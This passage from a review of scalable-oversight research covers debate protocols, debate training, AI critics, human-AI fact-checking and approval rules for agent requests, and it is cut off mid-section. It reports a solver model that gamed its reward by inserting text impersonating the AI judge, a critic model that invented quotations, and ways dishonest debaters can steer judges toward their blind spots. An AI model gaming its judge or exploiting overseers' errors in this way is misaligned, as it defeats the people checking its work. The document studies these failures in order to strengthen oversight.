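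### Training models with debate

All of these experiments used debaters who had not trained against their judges, but a judge's miss rate can rise steeply once a model has learned what the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate slows this rise. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters used in RLHF.

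Researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate training, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, not for judging or rewards.

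In ordinary training, the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. The solver's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up after reaching its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. A model trained with a program that checked the answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. On tasks where nobody can check the answers, a developer would not know when to stop training to keep accuracy from falling.

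They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which is a fair approximation of an overseer who barely checks the work. The model learned to exploit this judge faster, and a single critique protected the judge less well. The critic began inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply to the critic, accuracy rose nearly to the level the normal judge had reached with one critique. The extra reply made no difference with the normal judge. More rounds can therefore make up for some weakness in a judge, though the solver's replies also became more aggressive, with accusations in capital letters.

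The results depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, which persuaded this judge, and soon won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They cite a recent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

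The judge in these runs was always a model, and it never changed. Averaging its eight votes reduced random errors but not systematic ones. The study therefore shows how debate training performs with a normal judge and a deliberately weakened one, but not with a pool of judges in which one is much worse than the rest. Researchers could test that by training against several different judges and reporting how reliable each one remains, instead of averaging their results.

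Kenton and colleagues also tested how much a well-informed critic can help a poor judge. They trained one critic, using the true answers, to say whether a solution was right, and it became accurate. They rewarded another for getting the judge to reach the true verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect this was because the judge's verdicts were too erratic and too hard to change.

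## Debate rules that tolerate a limited share of wrong judgements

Real debate judges are often wrong, but in most of the mathematics of debate the judge never makes a mistake. The theory models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this model for questions that are too large for a person to judge directly. An AI system splits the question into sub-questions, then keeps splitting those until they are simple enough to put to a person. At each level, a fixed rule such as "yes if most of the answers below are yes" combines the answers into an answer for the level above. Splitting every question into ten, six times over, produces a million questions at the bottom. Nobody could answer them all, so the debaters follow one path down, and the judge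 answers only the question at the end of it.

The correct answer to the original question is whatever the rules would produce from the oracle's answers, so a mistake that people share still counts as correct.

The damage a wrong answer does depends on the rule that combines the answers. Suppose a claim rests on 99 yes-or-no answers. If all 99 must be yes, as with the steps of a proof, a single error overturns a true claim. People who are wrong 1% of the time, independently on each question, would get all 99 right only 37% of the time. If the rule is a majority vote and the true answer to 66 of the questions is yes, at least 17 errors are needed to change the result.

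A majority rule protects the claim only if people answer all 99 questions. In a debate, the judge answers only one, and the debaters influence which one. A dishonest debater can therefore steer the debate toward a question that the judge will get wrong.

### Letting the sceptic overwrite answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) replaces the assumption of a perfect oracle with the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose a set of up to a share ε of all questions. Whenever the debate calls for a human answer to a question in that set, he can replace the human's answer with any other.

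An honest Bob can use this allowance to correct every human mistake. With the same 99 questions, a majority rule and an ε of 5%, people make at most four errors and Bob can overwrite at most four answers. If Alice's claim is false, at most 49 of the true answers are yes. Human errors could raise that to 53, which is a majority, but Bob can bring it back to 49.

The drawback is that some true claims lose. A dishonest Bob can add four false answers to the four that people got wrong, so a true claim is safe only if at least 58 of the true answers are yes. Irving shows that Alice can win exactly when some argument for the statement survives changes to a share ε of the human answers.

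Bob's set has to cover every question that might come up, which makes it too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debaters have seen the main question. During the debate, Cliff decides whether to reject the human answer to a given question, and is reset each time to keep the choices consistent. Cliff is also tested on a random sample of questions to check that the rejections stay within ε. However, Cliff would have to work out the weak points of the argument before hearing it. Irving has no solution to this yet, and the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

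### A share of which questions?

An error rate of 1% means little until someone specifies which questions it covers. Irving considers both the questions people normally get and the questions that reach judges after the debaters have trained.

Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally get. Trained debaters have no reason to stick to normal questions, and a dishonest one does best by steering towards those that people get wrong. Judges could then be wrong on nearly every question they see, even if the 1% figure is correct for normal questions. Developers can avoid this by measuring the error rate ε on the questions that trained debaters actually ask, which they can take from the debates. But they still have to assume that people answer those questions well, and further training may change the questions.

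Measuring ε on ordinary questions can also make Bob too powerful. If there are 10,000 such questions, including the 99 that matter to Alice's claim, a 1% allowance lets Bob overwrite 100 answers. He could overwrite all 99, so Alice would lose however good the evidence was.

Wei Dai gives an extreme version of this problem in a comment on Irving's proposal. Suppose an oracle always correctly answers whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob can overwrite all the relevant ones.

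Dai also doubts that anyone can verify ε by experiment. To measure how often people are wrong, a researcher needs the true answers, and many of the questions that debate is meant to settle have no independent source for them.

In reply, Irving offers two ways to choose ε. Where more time and expertise lead to more accurate answers, developers can have a stronger team answer a sample of the questions again. By the arithmetic for planted cases, 299 answers without a disagreement would put the error rate at 1% or less with 95% confidence, but only if the stronger team is always right. The other option is to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that debate can tolerate while remaining useful, but the actual error rate could be higher. Dai's objection therefore still applies to any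 question on which the best available experts may share a mistake.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argues that a single error rate is too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and some of those mistakes are predictable enough to exploit. An ε measured on rested volunteers could be far below the same people's error rate at the end of a shift, and even further below the error rate of the weakest of them.

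### When neither debater can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can also win even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that it is not prime, but to find the false claim they would have to factor it, which no known method can do efficiently. Bob therefore has to guess which range to challenge. He almost certainly picks one where Alice's claim is true, and the judge correctly sides with her. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

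Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol that asks less of Bob:

1. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that sub-claim, and after a set number of rounds a human judges whatever claim they have reached.

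Alice scores points by predicting which way Bob's estimates are wrong. If one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low, so she gains very little from the hidden flaw.

Bob can cast the same kind of doubt on an honest argument, so an honest Alice needs an argument that small errors cannot overturn. The protocol measures this with a number ρ. A step is ρ-stable if, when each answer below a claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the claim has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, even if the answers tend to go wrong together. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the definition of stability in the 2025 version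 of the main theorem.

The theorem still assumes that the human answers at the bottom are right. Under the same definition, human errors could build up quickly. If ρ is 4 and people are wrong 5% of the time, the result could be wrong up to 20% of the time after one level and 80% after two. After three levels the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Independent errors would do much less harm, since they would rarely overturn a two-thirds majority.

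Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praises the mathematics but doubts that it should change many minds about whether obfuscation is a problem. In a comment on the protocol, Barnes notes that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth. They leave open how often there is enough such evidence, and whether a judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent.

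Charlie Steiner asks what would happen if people always found gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. Alice writes the sub-claims, so she could word them to exploit this bias. Irving replies that such a bias could make the answer wrong even if people judged every question in the tree, and calls it "a big issue". A debate protocol can at best reproduce the answer that all those judgements would give, unless it has an extra rule such as Bob's right to overwrite answers.

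It is also unclear whether models can learn to debate in this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two one-billion-parameter models as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, with larger AI models standing in for the human oracle. The models fell into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory and the training method, and argue that size alone does not explain it. But the models were tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about the systems that debate is meant to oversee.

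### Ninety-nine papers

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It bans fragile arguments outright:

1. Alice answers the main question, splits it into sub-questions and answers those too. The agreed rule for combining the sub-answers must produce Alice's main answer, or Alice loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the sub-answers. If this sensitivity, again written ρ, is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses immediately.
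3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the sub-questions at random, and Alice must defend the answer to it in the same way.
4. After *d* rounds, a person answers the question that is left. Alice wins if the two answers match.

In the paper's example, an AI agent doing social science claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, agree to accept this if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support it. If the claim is false, the true number is at most 49, so Alice must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one in four chance of choosing a paper she lied about.

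If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one lie is enough to turn a minority into a majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding the lie.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one random check hits a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

In this example, ρ is one divided by the chance in the last column, which gives 3.9 for 66 papers and 50 for 50 papers. If the limit on ρ is 4, the argument from 50 papers loses before anyone checks a paper, even if all 50 support the claim.

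For other rules, Bob gives each sub-answer a weight. Every set of errors that could change the result must have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This sum is ρ, the fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks each sub-question with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's main answer is false, the lies behind it have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one with probability at least 1/ρ, without needing to know which answers are lies. With 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and the weights add up to about 3.9.

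Bob has to hit a lie in every round, so the chance of catching Alice in one debate is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}$$

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, one debate has a one in 64 chance of catching a false answer. Running the debate 191 times, with one human judgement each time, would raise that chance to 95%. Splitting each question into 99 smaller ones, three times over, produces 970,299 questions at the bottom, so this takes far fewer human judgements than checking them all.

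Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking questions. In the same example, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 answers from the oracle, counting any that Bob looks up. Doing much better would require some insight into how people reach their judgements, which Li and colleagues think would be hard to get.

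The worst-case guarantee covers every question and every strategy Alice might use, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over many questions. But the worst-case guarantee does not extend to the judge, who is still right by definition.

If Alice knows which questions people systematically misjudge, Alice can lie on those questions. In the three-round example, Bob may reach a lie in only 1.6% of debates. If people are wrong on 1.6% of the questions that Bob's random choices reach, those could be exactly the questions Alice is lying about, and nobody would catch the lies. The protocol therefore tolerates systematic errors only if their share is below 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4, that limit is 25% for one round, 6% for two and 1.6% for three. Splitting a problem into more levels makes each question easier to judge but lowers the share of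 errors the protocol can tolerate.

### From bad people to bad answers

The debate theorems assume a limit on the share of wrong answers, but a designer is more likely to know something about the people giving them. Assigning questions at random turns that knowledge into a limit on wrong answers. If one of 20 people is always wrong, the others never are, and each question goes to one of them at random, then 5% of answers are wrong on average. This works only if the debaters can't see or influence who gets which question.

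Asking more people reduces the share of wrong judgements. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. Their protocols use one AI system instead of two debaters, and most rely on the result staying the same when a small share of the human answers change. A person can then check a random sample of the answers. If errors in 1% of the answers would not change the result, the person needs on the order of 100 checks, however many answers there are.

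The benefit of a majority vote depends on who is wrong and when:

| Source of the errors | Wrong answers with one person | Wrong answers with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of a large pool are always wrong | 5% | 0.7% |
| One of 20 people is always wrong | 5% | 0% |
| One of 20 is always wrong, and the rest are wrong 5% of the time at random | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| Everyone is wrong on the same 5% of questions | 5% | 5% |

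The 0.7% is the chance that at least two of the three people are bad. If only one person in a pool of 20 is bad, three different people can't include two bad ones, so that chance is zero.

With one person per question, the error rate is 5% in both the second and the last row, but the errors affect a debate very differently. Errors from one bad person fall on true and false answers alike, and Alice cannot plan around them. In a one-round debate with ρ = 4, an honest Alice would lose 5% of the time and a dishonest one at least 27.5% of the time, so repeating the debate would soon show which she is. If everyone shares a blind spot, Alice can lie about the questions it covers, and repeating the debate won't help.

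Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a checker who makes mistakes when testing a claim defended by one AI system. In their example, an organiser tests an AI-written conference schedule by drawing a requirement at random, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and comparing it with the records. The organiser rejects the schedule if a check fails and accepts it if enough checks pass in a row.

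Suppose that a properly done check exposes a false claim with probability *s*, and that the person does it properly with probability *c*. The person then catches a false claim at least *c* × *s* of the time, and *n* checks all pass it with a probability of at most

$$(1-cs)^n$$

Every extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. If *s* is one in four, as with the 66 papers, and the designer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims, the figures are as follows:

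| Chance of doing a check properly | Checks needed | True claims accepted, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 100% |
| 99.3% (a majority of three) | 11 | 92% |
| 95% | 12 | 54% |
| 80% | 14 | 4% |

Even a 5% error rate per check could block nearly half of all true claims. Having three people do each check fixes most of this but triples the human work.

The guarantee requires *c* to hold at every point in the review, whatever has happened so far. That rules out drawing one person at random to do all 12 checks. If one of 20 people approves everything and the other 19 never make mistakes, a single reviewer would accept a false claim 8% of the time, and more checks cannot bring that below 5%. Drawing a new person for each check reduces the rate to 3.9%.

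### Fewer judgements, each with more weight

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how little of a debate a judge needs to read. In their main method, cross-examination, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a long calculation, and the other, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs. In a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits (yes-or-no symbols) to identify the step and three more to check it.

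One paper defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide correctly. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input size. The paper puts it at around 20 for an input of a million bits. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, no debate protocol can do much better.

This takes far less work than the protocol with random checks because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty step and doesn't need to sample. The judge is also a fixed procedure that never makes errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a debate would need if it also had to consult people about their values.

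Because these rules require so few judgements, a developer can afford better judges and would not need to use the weakest people in the pool. Checking a million steps at a minute each would take one person 16,667 hours, but five specialists could each spend a working day on the disputed step for a total of 40 hours.

Nearly everything the judge reads in a debate only identifies which step to check, so the outcome depends on one judgement about that step. A judge who gets 5% of such steps wrong will get 5% of debates wrong. A majority of five judges with that error rate would be wrong only 0.12% of the time if their errors are independent.

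The debaters will look for steps where the specialists' errors are not independent. A dishonest Alice can put the mistake in a step that specialists tend to accept without scrutiny, and a dishonest Bob can attack a correct step that looks wrong to specialists. One mistake shared by the specialists would make no difference among 99 papers with a clear majority, but in cross-examination it decides the debate.

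## Making each judgement easier for the person who makes it

Cross-examination reduces a long debate to one disputed step, but somebody still has to judge that step correctly. A designer can try to make the step easier to judge instead of looking for a better judge, for example by pointing out a possible flaw or showing the relevant evidence.

An aid can raise average accuracy while making the weakest overseers less accurate. If four-fifths of raters gain 10 percentage points and the rest lose 20, the average rises by 4. Averaging over cases can also hide harm. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on assisting raters at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) describes how an AI assistant could improve overall accuracy while making raters less accurate whenever the assistant is wrong.

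### Pointing out a flaw

In AI critique, a second model looks for flaws in an output, and the overseer checks whether they are real. Checking a suspected flaw is often much easier than finding one. One programming task required a program to build a tree (a branching diagram) with a given number of points and a given total for the sizes of its branches. An AI judge tried the sample cases and accepted a faulty program. When a critic pointed out that the program would accept a request for three points and a total of three, although the smallest possible total for three points is five, the judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

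The example comes from experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a copy of that model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions that only the solver had defended. The gains below are in points out of 100 on a score that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

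| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic | How often the judge did its own checking, without and with a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 98% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 78% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 94% → 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 61% → 25% |

(The last column covers a sample of correct verdicts, and compares judges who saw only the solution with judges who also saw the critic's first message.)

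In the first three pairs, the critic lowered the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed its false alarm rate. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate. The size of the gain is less certain, since simpler instructions to the judge halved it for the larger Qwen pair.

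The last two judges gained nothing, and they mostly stopped checking solutions themselves once they had a critique to read. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues describe a program that gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The critic pointed this out, but the judge dismissed the objection, wrongly claiming that the program treated zero as a special case.

In these two pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so even a careful judge would have gained little from it. With only five pairs, the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both problems before relying on a critic.

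A judge did not need to be good at solving the problems to benefit from critique. Gemini 3 Flash benefited although it could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit. The comparison is rough because the logic puzzles were much harder, but it suggests that critique can help an incompetent overseer who is willing to check, though an inattentive one may treat the critique as a reason not to.

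All of these judges were models, and people may respond differently. The critics were also free to agree with the solver and had not been trained against the judge, whereas in the debate training described earlier, a critic rewarded for winning learned to invent quotations. The judges that benefited ended up within three points of the critic's score, so a worse critic would probably have misled them.

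### Showing the evidence without the verdict

People working with an AI critic do not always outperform the critic alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite evidence that a bug-finding model did better than individual people and that people using it did no better than the model alone. In their own study at Google DeepMind, they therefore looked for cases where the AI needed help.

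People recruited online and an AI fact-checker that searched the web judged whether sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. People were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

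Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters, about 72 people each, different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 hard sentences, the results depended on whether the AI's own verdict was right:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
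| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | clearly lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | clearly lower |
| Verdict and confidence | higher | lower |
| Opposing arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | no clear change | no clear change |

Only the quoted evidence clearly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong, despite repeated warnings that it could mislead them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same risk, that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to the AI.

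Whether deferring to the AI harms a weak rater depends on which cases they get. Someone who copied every AI verdict would be right on 87.7% of the full set, better than the average person working alone. On the 280 hard sentences, they would be right on 60.5%, well below the unaided average. Raters who copy also add nothing to the AI's own check, because they repeat all of its mistakes.

When several people rated each hard sentence with the help of quoted evidence, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. But the AI made about 236 mistakes on the full set, and no person would see roughly 125 of them under this scheme because the AI's confidence was above the cut-off.

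Raters from the same pool later repeated the task with more practice, and unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer made a clear difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. This suggests, though only weakly, that quoted evidence helps less skilled raters most, because the comparison is between group averages at two times rather than between weak and strong raters at the same time. Showing the AI's verdict is probably riskier for less skilled raters, since wrong AI suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists the most in the mammography experiment.

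### When people know the model is usually right

In many oversight jobs, people already know the AI's answer and have good reason to trust it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether simple aids help in this situation. They used two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have answered these unaided.

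In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting freely with a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who used it were right 69% of the time. A second group also read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting, and was right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model alone. In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong but produced no overall advantage.

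The second study gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also got six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

People with the guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Someone who copied GPT-4 on every question would have been right 75% of the time. The guidance made people less willing to accept GPT-4's right answers but no better at resisting its wrong ones.

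Guidance may have lowered the weakest participants' scores more than it lowered the average. Scores had a standard deviation of about six percentage points with guidance and four without. If they followed a bell curve, someone at the fifth percentile would score about 63% with guidance and 67% without. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Many participants treated finding nothing against an answer as evidence for it. One wrote that, since nothing they found specifically disputed the AI, the only possible conclusion was that it was correct. Experts who reviewed the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

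These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data. On general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. This would make sense if many people answered the questions they already knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

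If someone knows a share *k* of the answers, and the model is right on a share *m* of the others, this strategy has an accuracy of

$$k + (1-k)\,m$$

With *k* at 30% and *m* at 75%, the person scores 82.5% without catching any of the model's errors. Someone who knows none of the answers scores 75%, the same as the model. The strategy therefore gives no protection against the model's mistakes when the overseer is weak, and it stops helping anyone once the model can correctly answer every question its overseers can.

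The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions could have caused both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also did not appear in questions about long stories, where participants had too little time to read the text and so could not already know the answer.

Recchia and colleagues tested only simple aids on non-experts, and they say better methods, such as debates with several rounds, might succeed. They recommend comparing any oversight method with simply accepting the model's answer. The fact-checking scheme did better than that baseline, but people helped only where the AI was unsure.

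### Asking specialists only about their own field

Some questions span so many fields that no single person can answer them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) suggest asking each specialist a narrower question. A cardiologist who can't identify a patient's illness may still be sure that it isn't heart disease.

Their method estimates how often an AI system is right on multiple-choice questions:

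1. Each of the *K* possible answers belongs to one specialist's field.
2. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the one in their field.
3. If the specialist says yes, the developer has the correct answer. If the specialist says no, that option is ruled out.
4. The developer measures *e*, the share of ruled-out options that the AI system had chosen.

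Using only the questions where the specialist said no, the estimate is

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (K-1)\,e$$

When the AI system is wrong, it has chosen one of *K* − 1 wrong options. The specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so on average *e* counts only one mistake in *K* − 1. The formula therefore multiplies *e* by *K* − 1 to get the full error rate. With four options and an *e* of 10%, the error rate is 30% and the system's accuracy is 70%.

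Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the developer needs more of them. With four options and 70% accuracy, an equally precise estimate takes about 3.9 times as many labels. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues tried the method on several existing sets of questions. On a set of medical abstracts, it estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 70.4% using ordinary labels. They also used the estimates to choose between AI agent designs, and the chosen designs did better than standard hand-made ones. But the researchers generated the specialists' answers from the known correct ones, so the experiments show that the statistics work but don't test whether real specialists would be reliable.

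A single bad specialist can distort the accuracy estimate a lot. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, with correct answers and mistakes spread evenly over the fields. If one of the four specialists says no to everything, they will rule out the correct answer whenever it is in their field. The system's right answers in that field then count as mistakes, and the estimate falls to 56%.

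A specialist who says yes to everything can do more harm. Nobody rules out that specialist's option, so if a system chose it every time it made a mistake, none of its mistakes would be caught. The estimate would be 100%, even though the system was wrong on 30% of questions. With one specialist per field, the method therefore has no useful worst-case guarantee against even one bad overseer.

Developers could look for such specialists by asking all four the same sample of questions. If the fields don't overlap, exactly one specialist should say yes to each question. This check would miss shared errors, such as when the cardiologist and the lung specialist both mistake a heart condition for a lung disease. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling such biased or noisy answers, but leave adding them to their own method for later work.

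Narrower questions should help overseers who lack broad knowledge, but they do nothing for those who don't look. The estimate also describes a system's average accuracy over many questions. One specialist's objection can block a particular answer, but an answer isn't safe to act on just because no one objected.

### Replacing the weak overseer with a model

If an aid can't make someone a reliable overseer, a designer could give the job to a model. This worked well for most of the fact-checking and for dangerous commands, where Anthropic's classifier caught far more than human testers did. Models have been much less successful at judging AI safety research.

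*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which of two proposed safety research projects experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would match them 77% of the time. Most of the other models scored close to chance, although with so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points.

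Models often changed their preferences when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. Allowing more reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but did not consistently help the other models.

The 77% figure makes human experts look more consistent than they usually are. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time on which of two proposals for the same question was better. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement was 49% overall, but 68% among judgements they felt strongly confident about. The final test kept only confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points higher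 out of five.

Discussion alone therefore did not make the experts agree more, just as it did not make human debate judges more accurate. It may have made the experts' confidence more informative, but only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion came from strongly confident researchers, so this subset excludes most of the difficult judgements.

The experts also had only about six minutes to rate each proposal and another four to discuss it. One reader objected in a comment on *TASTE* that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might raise both scores, and it is not obvious which would rise more.

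We also can't tell from an average of 77% how well the weakest researcher would do. If that person matched the labels only 55% of the time, replacing them with Fable 5 would help slightly, but replacing them with a typical colleague would help much more. A model makes more sense as a replacement where it outperforms the best people available, or where the developer can't find enough good people.

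When one model replaces a pool of 50 reviewers, its blind spots also affect every case, whereas a bad reviewer in that pool would see only about 2% of cases if they were assigned at random. Once an AI system trained against that model finds a weakness, it can exploit that weakness wherever the model is used.

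## Approval rules and limits on what one person can release

Whether the reviewer is a person or a model, a wrong verdict does harm only if the approval rules let it take effect. Suppose two people review an agent's request to delete a database. The agent has to get past only one of them if either can approve the request alone, but it has to get past both if either can refuse it.

### One approval or one veto

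If two people review each request and either can approve it, they let through at least as many dangerous requests as the weaker reviewer would alone. If both must approve, they let through no more than the stronger reviewer would alone. Both limits hold even if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. The table shows what would happen with several reviewers like them, if their errors were independent and each also refused 3% of safe requests. (Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all permission prompts.)

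| Reviewers | Dangers let through if anyone can approve | Dangers let through if anyone can veto | Safe requests blocked if anyone can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 3% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 74.6% | 5.9% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 48.1% | 14.1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 23.2% | 26.3% |
| 21 | over 99.9% | 4.6% | 47.3% |

Bringing the miss rate below 5% takes 21 reviewers, each with a veto, and they block nearly half of all safe requests. At 20 seconds per review, 100 requests a day would take them a combined 11 hours and 40 minutes. Two reviewers who each missed 20% of dangerous requests would do better, letting through 4% of dangerous requests and blocking 5.9% of safe ones.

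To stop a dangerous request when *f* reviewers approve everything, a majority vote needs at least *f* + 1 good reviewers, but a veto rule needs only one. However, a veto rule also lets one person who refuses everything stop all work.

A designer can also choose a rule in between. Suppose that two of five reviewers approve everything, and the other three are wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another:

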